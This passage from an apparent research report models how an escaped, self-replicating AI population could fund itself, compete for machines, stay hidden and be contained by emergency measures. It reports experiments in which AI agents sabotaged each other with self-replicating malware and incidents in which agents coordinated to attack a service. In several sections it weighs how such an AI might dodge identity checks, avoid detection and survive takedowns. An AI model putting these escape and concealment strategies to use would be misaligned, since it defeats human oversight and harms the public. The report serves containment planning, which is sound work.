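Identity requirements are only as effective as the checks that enforce them. Fortune (2025) reported that North Korean workers got jobs at cryptocurrency companies in 2025 by using AI to pretend they were in another country. There was still a person behind each of those jobs. Exchanges that ask customers for identification also let criminal money through. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that an address at Binance received more than $700,000, nearly all its funding, from accounts at the exchange Coinbase. The US Treasury has attributed that address to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel.

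Those cases show how people with real documents get past the checks. An AI without documents would have to use a false identity, take over somebody else's account or get a person to act for it. Greater skill would probably make all three easier. But a human helper could keep the money, talk to the police or stop answering, and a population of copies that split its money among 10,000 accounts would need thousands of identities. Splitting the money protects the copies from the scrutiny that large sums attract, but it raises the total cost of identities, although the cost per copy stays about the same as the population grows.

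### Agents that can already pay

Companies are building ways for AI agents to pay for things themselves. Qu and colleagues cite two payment frameworks, x402 and Google's AP2, as examples of how software could authorise and complete payments without a person. They add that some sellers of AI model access already take cryptocurrency, and that some cloud services are starting to. Allen and colleagues describe pilot projects by traditional finance companies, but say that cryptocurrency is still little used for payments and that its supporters have yet to show with numbers that it suits agents better than ordinary payment systems.

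An agent that shops for a user normally spends the user's money, so the bank knows whose account it is and can ask that person about a strange purchase. If an escaped AI took over such an account, the owner might notice the charges, as with a stolen cloud account, but an agent with its own wallet has no owner to notice them.

As more legitimate agents hold wallets, an automated payment for computing power will look less suspicious. But the companies that design these payment systems could require each agent to have a registered owner, which is easier before millions of agents depend on the system.

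The main US rule on who counts as a financial business when dealing in virtual currency is 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, which predates such agents. The guidance separates "users" of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators". According to Allen and colleagues, it treats only the last two as money transmitters, which must register and guard against money laundering. An agent that spends what it has earned resembles a user, so the duty to check identities would fall on any exchange it dealt with. But an agent that was paid in cryptocurrency and rented its machines with cryptocurrency might never deal with an exchange. Only the company renting out the chips would then be in a position to ask who the customer was.

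## Competition from other AIs

An escaped AI would share the internet with a great many other AI systems, nearly all of them legal. It would compete with them for paid work and for machines, and defenders would use AI against it. Its own copies could also interfere with each other.

| Competition | Main rivals | Does it tighten as copies multiply? |
|---|---|---|
| For income | Legal AI services | Barely, until the copies do a noticeable share of all AI work |
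| For machines | Botnets, other escaped AIs, paying customers | Yes, once the copies hold a large share of the machines |
| From defenders' AIs | Security teams and software makers | Partly, because attacks reveal which flaws to fix |
| Among its own copies | Copies and their descendants | Yes, unless they coordinate |

### Selling work that legal AIs also sell

The earlier estimates of a copy's income assumed that clients would keep paying what they had paid human freelancers, a median of $200 per project. But a client who can get the same work from a legally operated AI service for $60 has little reason to pay a stranger $200. A copy that attempted five projects a day and had daily costs of $150 would need at least $73 per accepted project to break even if its work were as good as Fable 5.2's, and at least $141 if it were as good as Opus 5.5's.

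Using a model directly is already much cheaper than that. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the roughly 70,000 tokens that Kimi 3.1 Pro wrote for an average professional task would cost $2.80. This figure leaves out the text the model reads, failed attempts and the time somebody spends checking the result, so finished work will cost more, perhaps tens of dollars.

Suppose legal sellers compete until the price of an accepted project, p, only just covers their costs. If a legal AI spends c_L on each attempt and clients accept a share a_L of its work, then:

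p = c_L / a_L

An escaped copy that spends c_E per attempt, and has a share a_E of its work accepted, makes a profit per attempt of:

p × a_E − c_E = c_L × (a_E / a_L) − c_E

The copy's acceptance rate matters only relative to its rivals' rate, so getting better at the work doesn't help if the rivals improve equally. The table assumes that the copy makes five attempts a day and that each attempt costs it $30. An attempt costs a legal seller $25, since the seller can get cheaper chips by signing a long contract.

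| Copy's work accepted | Legal AI's work accepted | Price per accepted project | Copy's surplus per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 41.3% | $61 | −$86 |
| 41.3% | 41.3% | $61 | −$25 |
| 82.6% | 82.6% | $30 | −$25 |
| 41.3% | 21.3% | $117 | $92 |

Both sides are twice as good in the third row as in the second, but the copy loses the same amount of money. The copy can grow only in the last row, where it is well ahead of its rivals, and even there b is 0.06 instead of the 0.175 calculated earlier for the same quality of work.

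Competition from other AIs would reduce each escaped copy's income by about the same amount however many copies there were, unless the population were enormous. Ten thousand copies on 20,000 H100s would use less than 0.05% of the world's AI hardware, too little to affect the price of AI work. Competition would increase over time as the lawful AI industry grows.

Prices might not fall all the way to cost, because AI sellers may collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight AI agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. An escaped AI could profit from such an arrangement by selling slightly below the agreed price. But eight sellers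 can watch each other far more easily than the thousands in a real market can.

Legal AIs could also raise an escaped AI's costs. Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smarter AI will push up the rent on chips. Patel reckons that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer at today's pay, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, nearly ten times the current rent. The two-chip copy would then pay about $1,370 a day instead of $142, far more than even Fable 5.2's earnings of $413.

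Patel's figure depends on engineers' pay not falling, but abundant AI labour would probably lower it, so chip rents may rise much less. Either way, the customer who earns the most from a chip can outbid everyone else for it, and an escaped AI with an average model would not be that customer.

### Malware that evicts its rivals

Criminals have fought over hijacked machines for years. The best-documented fight involves Mirai, malware that took over cameras, routers and other cheap devices in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later peaked at about 600,000. Once on a device, Mirai removed competing malware, including other versions of itself, and closed the entry points it had used.

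After Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, rival versions multiplied. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate networks of control servers. The original botnet was dominant in early October, but two newer ones had overtaken it by the middle of the month. Operators also attacked each other. By a separate count, Mirai botnets attacked 26 of 93 groups of control servers at least once. An open-weight model would probably lead to similar rivalry, since anyone could release another version.

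Rapid improvement didn't guarantee success. One strain that changed very quickly ranked only 19th of the 33 by traffic, while the top-ranked strain showed no sign of changing.

Later malware also shut out rivals. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* reports that five of the seven closed additional entry points, which stopped rivals from using them. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes criminal groups using three widely available families of malware to fight over home routers. All three families can take a device from another group.

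These evictions often don't last. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues studied a botnet that closed four entry points on every device it infected. Hajime reached about 95,000 active devices and had never launched an attack, so some people suspected its author wanted to protect the devices. But the median infection lasted about five hours, because owners often restarted their devices. A restart removed Hajime and presumably its protection, leaving the device open to whichever malware arrived next.

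A rival AI makes an escaped AI run short of free machines sooner. With a daily spread rate of b = 0.10 and a daily removal rate of d = 0.04, the escaped AI needs at least 40% of machines (d/b) to be free to avoid shrinking. A rival with b = 0.12 and the same removal rate keeps spreading until only 33% are free. At that point the escaped AI is shrinking by 0.7% a day, and it eventually disappears.

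Now suppose both AIs become twice as good at spreading, so that b is 0.20 for the escaped AI and 0.24 for the rival. As with the price of work, the shared improvement cancels out. The rival fills more of the machines than before, and the escaped AI still shrinks by 0.7% a day.

The escaped AI's own numbers affect its growth only once it holds a large share of the machines. Until then, its growth depends on the share held by rivals. If rivals already held 60%, the example population could not grow beyond its first copy, but if they held 5%, they would barely slow it.

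Competition of this kind may be one reason botnets struggle to sustain themselves. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen) used 7,500 decoy devices and recorded 300 million attempts to break in. It found that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators hadn't kept starting new infections, because each infected device infected fewer than one other on average. An escaped AI has no operator to restart it, so the same conditions would end it. However, frequent device reboots also keep infections short, and they may limit the spread more than competition does.

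AI copies might have to compete harder for machines than Mirai did. Mirai removed rival malware from the routers it infected, even though two small programs can run on the same router. An 80-gigabyte H100 can't hold two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, which take up 54 gigabytes each.

Rivals can also avoid each other. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, another descendant of Mirai, for more than eight months and found that only 0.8% of their internet addresses overlapped. Hajime had 10 ways into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. Böck and colleagues suspect that the operators deliberately chose different ones to get devices to themselves. If two escaped AIs divided the internet like this, neither would limit the other much.

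### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before an escaped AI exploits them. (They can also use it to detect copies, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts.) In a test described in the same article as the pricing game, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for unknown flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266, using about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and agents running Opus 4.8 found 41. Another AI agent decided which findings were new and valid.

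Anthropic also had Mythos Preview agents search separately, each in an assigned part of the code. They found 21 flaws, only 12 of which the cooperating agents had also found. About half of the 266 flaws the cooperating agents found were in the core code, which both groups searched, so together the groups found about 140 flaws there. If the searches were independent and every flaw were equally easy to find, the core code would contain about 230 flaws (133 × 21 / 12). The true number is probably higher because some flaws are harder to find than others, so an attacker with the same model would still have many left to find.

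The test measured how well AI finds flaws, but not how well it repairs them. Somebody has to write each repair, and then the owner of every affected device has to install it, which can take years. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues tracked infections from January 2016 to May 2020 and found that Mirai's variants were still among the dominant kinds. One of the weaknesses Mozi exploits dates from 2008.

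Antonakakis and colleagues explain that repairs are so slow because many cheap devices have no automatic updates, manufacturers stop supporting devices that people still use, and nobody has a reliable way to contact the owners. Alrawi, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *The Circle Of Life*, warned that defences might not be adequate to clean up another outbreak like Mirai. But repairs can be quick where automatic updates exist. When a Mirai variant attacked Deutsche Telekom's routers in November 2016, the company could patch them quickly with little effort from customers.

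Warnings also reach defenders slowly. *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) found that malicious addresses and similar signs of attack were active for an average of 21 days before shared lists included them. A population that doubled every five days would grow about 18-fold in that time.

AI shortens some of these delays more than others. Suppose defenders take 30 days to find a flaw and 10 to write the repair, and owners take another 60 to install it. If AI made the defenders ten times as fast but owners no faster, the total would fall from 100 days to 64. If AI also made the attacker ten times as fast at finding flaws, the attacker would have more than six times as many usable flaws at any moment as before. On machines that update themselves within a day, the total would fall from 41 days to 5, and the attacker would have only about 20% more usable flaws than before.

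A larger population of copies would make more attacks, which would help defenders see which flaws to fix first. This negative feedback works only on machines that receive updates. Repairs that defenders make in advance don't depend on the number of copies. They lower the maximum population by leaving fewer machines to hijack.

Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive AIs onto the internet as a kind of white blood cell. Such an AI could close a flaw in a device without waiting for the owner to act. But it would change people's devices without their permission, as Hajime did, and it might break some of them.

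### How long a lead lasts

In each of these contests, the escaped AI's skill relative to its competitors matters more than its absolute skill, so competition limits it much less if it is ahead. An AI that could do any office job would dominate today's freelance market, but it would earn no more than its competitors if every legal AI could do the same. Competition therefore becomes a stronger limit as AI improves generally, whereas rent, account closures and failed copying mostly become weaker limits as the escaped AI improves.

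Whether an escaped AI is ahead of its competitors depends on where it came from. An open-weight model would start out behind the best closed models, which legitimate companies and defenders can use. A model stolen from a developer before its release might be ahead of everything else in use, but its weights would stay the same while other models improved. For example, Opus 5.5 overtook Fable 5 at freelance work within about four months.

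An escaped AI could switch to newer open-weight models as they came out, but everyone else could run the same models. To stay ahead, it would have to improve itself faster than whole companies improve their models.

Still, a population that doubles every five days would double 24 times in the four months before its rivals caught up, and with no other limit it would grow almost 17-million-fold. The ceiling would stop it long before that, but by the time its rivals caught up, the AI would already hold most of the machines it could reach. So competition is a much better limit on a mediocre AI that escapes into a world of better ones than on an AI with a large lead.

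The gap in skill between an escaped AI and other AIs also matters only where it has rivals. A television box that its manufacturer has abandoned has no AI defending it, so an escaped AI needs only enough skill to take it over, however skilled other AIs are. Better AI in general would help protect such machines only if somebody paid to use it there, and most owners don't know there is a problem.

### When copies get in each other's way

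Copies of one model have no lead over each other. They also need the same jobs and machines, so they might be each other's closest competitors.

Anthropic tested how instances of one model behave when their goals conflict. In each run, three instances had to convert the same Python program, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic tested several Claude models, with 120 four-hour runs for each.

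With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other by disabling accounts, shutting down programs and using self-replicating malware.

The models differed in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one instance locked the others out or the fight was still going after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. Mythos instances often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to a performance contest between their versions, and the losers then gave up the task they had been set.

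So identical weights don't make copies cooperate. But the instances fought because of their instructions, and the researchers had made sure only one of the three could succeed. Copies of an escaped AI would more likely share a goal and know about each other from the start. The newer models usually stopped fighting once they understood the situation, which suggests open conflict between copies will become less common as models become more capable.

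A less dramatic experiment in the same article is probably a better guide to an escaped AI. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Nobody had given these agents different goals, but they all tried to get their requests in first, much as copies of the Slammer worm clogged the network they were using to spread.

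Copies also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose an identical name for their code branch. If 30 copies of an escaped AI overlapped as much in choosing targets, they would pick at most 13 different machines, and b would fall to 43% of what it would be if each picked a different one. Copies could also choose the same paid work. In another test, agents were asked to make something impressive, and over half built one of the same two kinds of program. Ten thousand copies offering the same service could flood a small market, even though they would barely affect the market for AI work as a whole.

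Copies with different experiences would differ more, as Anthropic points out. They could also divide up the work, as the replicas of the Toronto worm did by reserving targets. But dividing the work gets harder as the group grows. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together, the share of their changes that made it into the finished code fell as the groups got larger, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models kept the share high, mostly by avoiding each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high share with real collaboration. This negative feedback therefore weakens as models become more capable, like most of the others.

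### Whether rivals would cooperate

AI agents have already cooperated without being asked. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used each other's discoveries, and that one decided to continue because its "peers" were doing the same. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, instances of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents from other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts those agents had created.

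Developers have good commercial reasons to make agents better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that companies will train agents to coordinate instead of relying on clever prompts. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes such training helped cause the July attack by teaching agents to defer to other agents.

Two escaped AIs that cooperated would still compete for machines. They could stop evicting each other, which would lower the removal rate for both, but a machine that holds one AI's copy would still have no room for the other's. In the earlier example, the rival with the slightly higher b crowded out the other population without ever attacking it. To avoid that, the two AIs would have to divide the machines or merge.

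Worse, legal AIs might help an escaped one. There are far more of them, and many have access to computing power, money and passwords. The cases above involved agents from the same developer, and usually the same model, so they are weak evidence that an agent from one company would help one from another. Anderson recommends that developers use different models to monitor AIs, ideally from different families, because instances of one model are likely to go wrong together. The same advice would apply to AIs that defend networks, since whatever caused the escaped AI to misbehave might also affect defenders running the same model.

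### Selection among copies

If copies differ, those that spread best will become more common. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Exact copies of the same weights don't meet the first condition, but they could come to differ in the notes they leave for their successors, their tools or their savings, and could pass these differences on. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulated fleet, savings alone affected how fast nodes reproduced.

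Copies that spread better take the losers' places, which could undercut the idea that competition limits growth. But selection on speed alone is slow. If one copy in 1,000 had b = 0.12 and the rest had b = 0.10, the faster type would need 345 days to become half the population. If growth continued at 6% a day, the original type would have multiplied nearly a billionfold by then, so the population would reach other limits long before selection changed it much.

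A copy can spread well without adding to the population. If it takes over another copy's machine, it gains a descendant but the population loses a member, so N stays the same. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection typically favours selfish behaviour. Taking machines from other copies is a clear example, and versions of the Mirai botnet did this to each other. A population full of such copies could spend much of its effort replacing its own members.

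Takedowns would select among agents much faster. Anderson argues that any process that removes groups of agents will favour the most covert and persistent ones. Anderson's example, the return of the OpenAI agents' message board, is weak because new agents rather than survivors rebuilt it. But the argument holds for copies that survive a takedown and then replicate.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 is harder to find, and each takedown removes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of the hard-to-find ones. Each takedown then multiplies the ratio of hard-to-find copies to ordinary ones by five. After five takedowns, about three-quarters of the remaining copies would be hard to find, and the sixth takedown would remove only 60% of the copies, compared with 90% for the first.

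## Emergency response: whether visible growth provokes stronger action

The limits described so far mostly work under ordinary rules. Cloud companies close accounts that break their terms, and police wait for warrants. If an escaped AI did enough damage or frightened enough people, governments and companies might take steps that they would normally reject as too disruptive. This would create negative feedback on the AI's growth, because more copies would cause more harm and alarm, which would lead people to take stronger measures.

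The emergency response would probably strengthen in steps rather than smoothly. Emergency measures remove no copies until somebody decides there is an emergency.

### What each measure would cost the public

| Measure | Effect on the AI's growth | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patches | Leaves fewer machines to hijack | Websites go offline for hours or days |
| Quarantine by internet providers | Cuts off copies on household devices | Those households lose their internet connection |
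| Suspension of chip rental | Shuts down rented copies and prevents new ones | Legal AI services and researchers lose their machines |
| Disconnection of networks | Slows copying and coordination everywhere | Banking, public safety and most other services suffer |

Stronger action would be much more disruptive and expensive. Most homes with a device in the Kimwolf botnet have only one or two infected devices, so quarantining all two million would disconnect at least a million households. Suspending the rental of a million H100s would cost about $71 million a day in rent alone, and customers presumably get more value from the chips than they pay. A complete suspension would also shut down much of what OpenAI and Anthropic offer, since both mostly rent their chips. A government would more likely suspend only new or unverified customers, which would leave copies of the AI running on older or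 stolen accounts.

Nobody could keep such costly measures in place for long. Suppose a population normally grows at 6% a day and shrinks at 20% a day during an emergency. A ten-day emergency would leave about 14% of the copies, and the population would recover about 33 days after the emergency ended. Keeping the population steady in the long run would require a state of emergency 23% of the time. At Fable 5.2's earnings (b = 0.175, d = 0.04), that rises to 40%, so containing a more capable AI would cost the public considerably more.

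### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, examines three measures even more drastic than most of these. Each could conceivably reach the whole world, and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone. The study assumes that the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and that it threatens an imminent catastrophe.

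One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the effect on computers is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. Damage to power and communications might also hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI.

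Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways:

- Stopping traffic between networks would require control over nearly all the main backbone companies, many of them outside the United States.
- Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier because American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could probably manage without names.
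- Disconnecting the physical links would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of submarine cables, satellites and private connections. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. In the growth equation, it lowers b but does little to raise d. A copy that rents its machine would lose its clients and use up its savings, but a copy on a hijacked machine could wait. Meanwhile, people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

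The third option is to release other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, partly because a hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines where it could. But they are speculative, and a hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue AI.

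Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide. This conclusion doesn't cover earlier action, because the study deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer recommends planning with other countries in advance, which would make coordinated local and national responses possible.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the impossible cases, the paper argues for investing immediately in resilience to restrict what an AI can attack. Regaining control could presumably go from extremely costly to impossible while officials were still deciding what to do.

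### Who would declare an emergency

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also lack a shared view of the warning signs. Somani and colleagues recommend common criteria for detection, regular exercises and better tracking of computing power, and say that governments should consider mandatory reporting.

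Some reporting duties now exist. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both mention loss of control. The California law, as passed in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. An escaped AI population that doubled every five days would grow eightfold in 15 days. The European code, as published in 2025, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

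A quiet escape might not trigger the California duty. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer can also qualify if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Both sets of rules also put the duty on developers, who may not know that a copy of their open-weight model is replicating on someone else's computer.

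*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to come early enough for countries to contain an incident together. One of its eight proposed criteria calls for escalation as soon as a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. That criterion would suit a fast-growing population much better than waiting for damage.

Officials would also need to know that an AI was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until the second turn, about one game week later, and attribution emerged as a key need. A week is plausible, but the organisers chose it, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take in a real attack.

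According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

### Conficker and the limits of containment

The Conficker worm started infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. It reached millions of machines. Each day they checked a new list of web addresses for instructions, so whoever registered those addresses first could control what the machines received.

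In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of companies, researchers and internet bodies, later known as the Conficker Working Group. It registered or blocked the addresses in advance. When the worm's creators raised the number from 250 a day to 50,000, the group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries and territories within weeks to help. The creators still got an update through by another route in April, but the group largely kept them from using the network.

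Cleaning the machines went much worse. Millions stayed infected, and the group called this its biggest failure in its own review. Blocking the worm's orders was still worth doing because, unlike independent copies of an AI, the worm did little without them.

The coalition also took nearly three months to form. A population that doubled every five days would grow about 100,000-fold in that time.

### The PHP emergency

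The response to two flaws in PHP in October 2026 was much faster. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) warned that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The fixes came out on 21 October. Within about a day, the British government had taken down dozens of its own sites, McElroy (2026) reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*.

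The Dutch government suspended several services, including DigiD, the login people use to deal with public bodies, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation took some systems offline until it could patch them. This left some users temporarily unable to read parts of Wikipedia, according to 阿利恩 Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (2026).

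This speed was possible because each organisation could protect its own systems without a court order or anyone else's agreement, and because the largest web hosts had received the fixes early. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes months of confidential preparation and says the secrecy largely held. It failed near the end, when identifiers for the flaws circulated publicly on 20 October, and the developers brought the release forward by a day.

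Attackers also started early, making their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). But no wave of successful attacks followed. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that he had seen no evidence of any breach. He attributed this partly to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit.

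So officials accepted real disruption before anyone had confirmed serious harm. An escaped AI might therefore provoke a strong response while it was still small, if experts could explain the danger and tell people what to do about it. The Dutch security expert Bert Hubert, quoted by MoveTheNeedle.news, thinks publicity was essential because policymakers "only start taking it seriously" once a problem is in the news. Many other countries received the same warning and reacted less drastically than the Netherlands, which suggests that the threshold for drastic action depends on more than the facts.

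The emergency continued after the first fixes. On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of these patches completed an earlier fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. If enough people decide it did, the next warning may need to be more alarming to get the same response.

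### Growing fast or staying hidden

Suppose people raise the alarm at 10,000 copies, and emergency measures take effect 14 days later. A population that doubles every five days would have about 70,000 copies by then, while one that doubles every 30 days would have fewer than 14,000. Faster growth triggers the response sooner but leaves many more copies to remove when the measures take effect.

Slow growth has a less obvious disadvantage. A population needs longer to reach a given size, and every copy could give itself away on every day it runs. If the population grows steadily from N₀ to N at a rate r, the total exposure is:

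copy-days = (N − N₀) / r

The table assumes that each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of revealing the whole population.

| Doubling time | Time from 10 to 10,000 copies | Copy-days | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 50 days | 72,000 | 49% |
| 30 days | 299 days | 432,000 | 1.3% |

Each slow copy would have to be one-sixth as noticeable per day for the slow population to have the same chance of staying hidden as the fast one. That may be possible if the slow copies do freelance work while the fast copies break into companies. Stopping at 1,000 copies wouldn't keep the population hidden indefinitely, because at the same odds somebody would discover it after about 100 days on average.

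Slow growth also gives other limits more time to work. In 299 days, owners can patch machines, banks can close accounts, and rival models can overtake the AI. But the extra time can also help the AI, because the world's stock of AI chips will be about 2.7 times as large by then if it keeps growing at its recent rate.

### Capability and dependence

A more capable AI could probably hide better, partly because it might need fewer copies to do the same work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "evidence of strategic concealment" as a sign of Level 4 on its five-level warning scale. Successful concealment would leave no such evidence, so the most skilful AI could be rated lower than a clumsy one.

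People could also react sooner to a more capable AI. A developer that discovered its best model had been stolen would have reason to raise the alarm over a single copy, whereas few people would treat one copy of a small open-weight model as an emergency. The effect of capability therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the escape itself.

Society's growing dependence on AI would make drastic measures harder to use. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy, and expects agents might replace people in some roles. If they do, suspending chip rental would stop that work, and the people who once did it might not be available. Leaders would then tolerate more harm before acting. If the number of escaped copies doubled every five days, a delay of only about 17 days would leave ten times as many to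 remove.

Defenders depend on AI too, so a suspension of chip rental would switch off the systems they use to search for copies unless the government exempted those systems. Agreeing in advance on exemptions for users such as hospitals and security teams would make a suspension much less disruptive. But an escaped AI could then keep running by taking over an exempt account.
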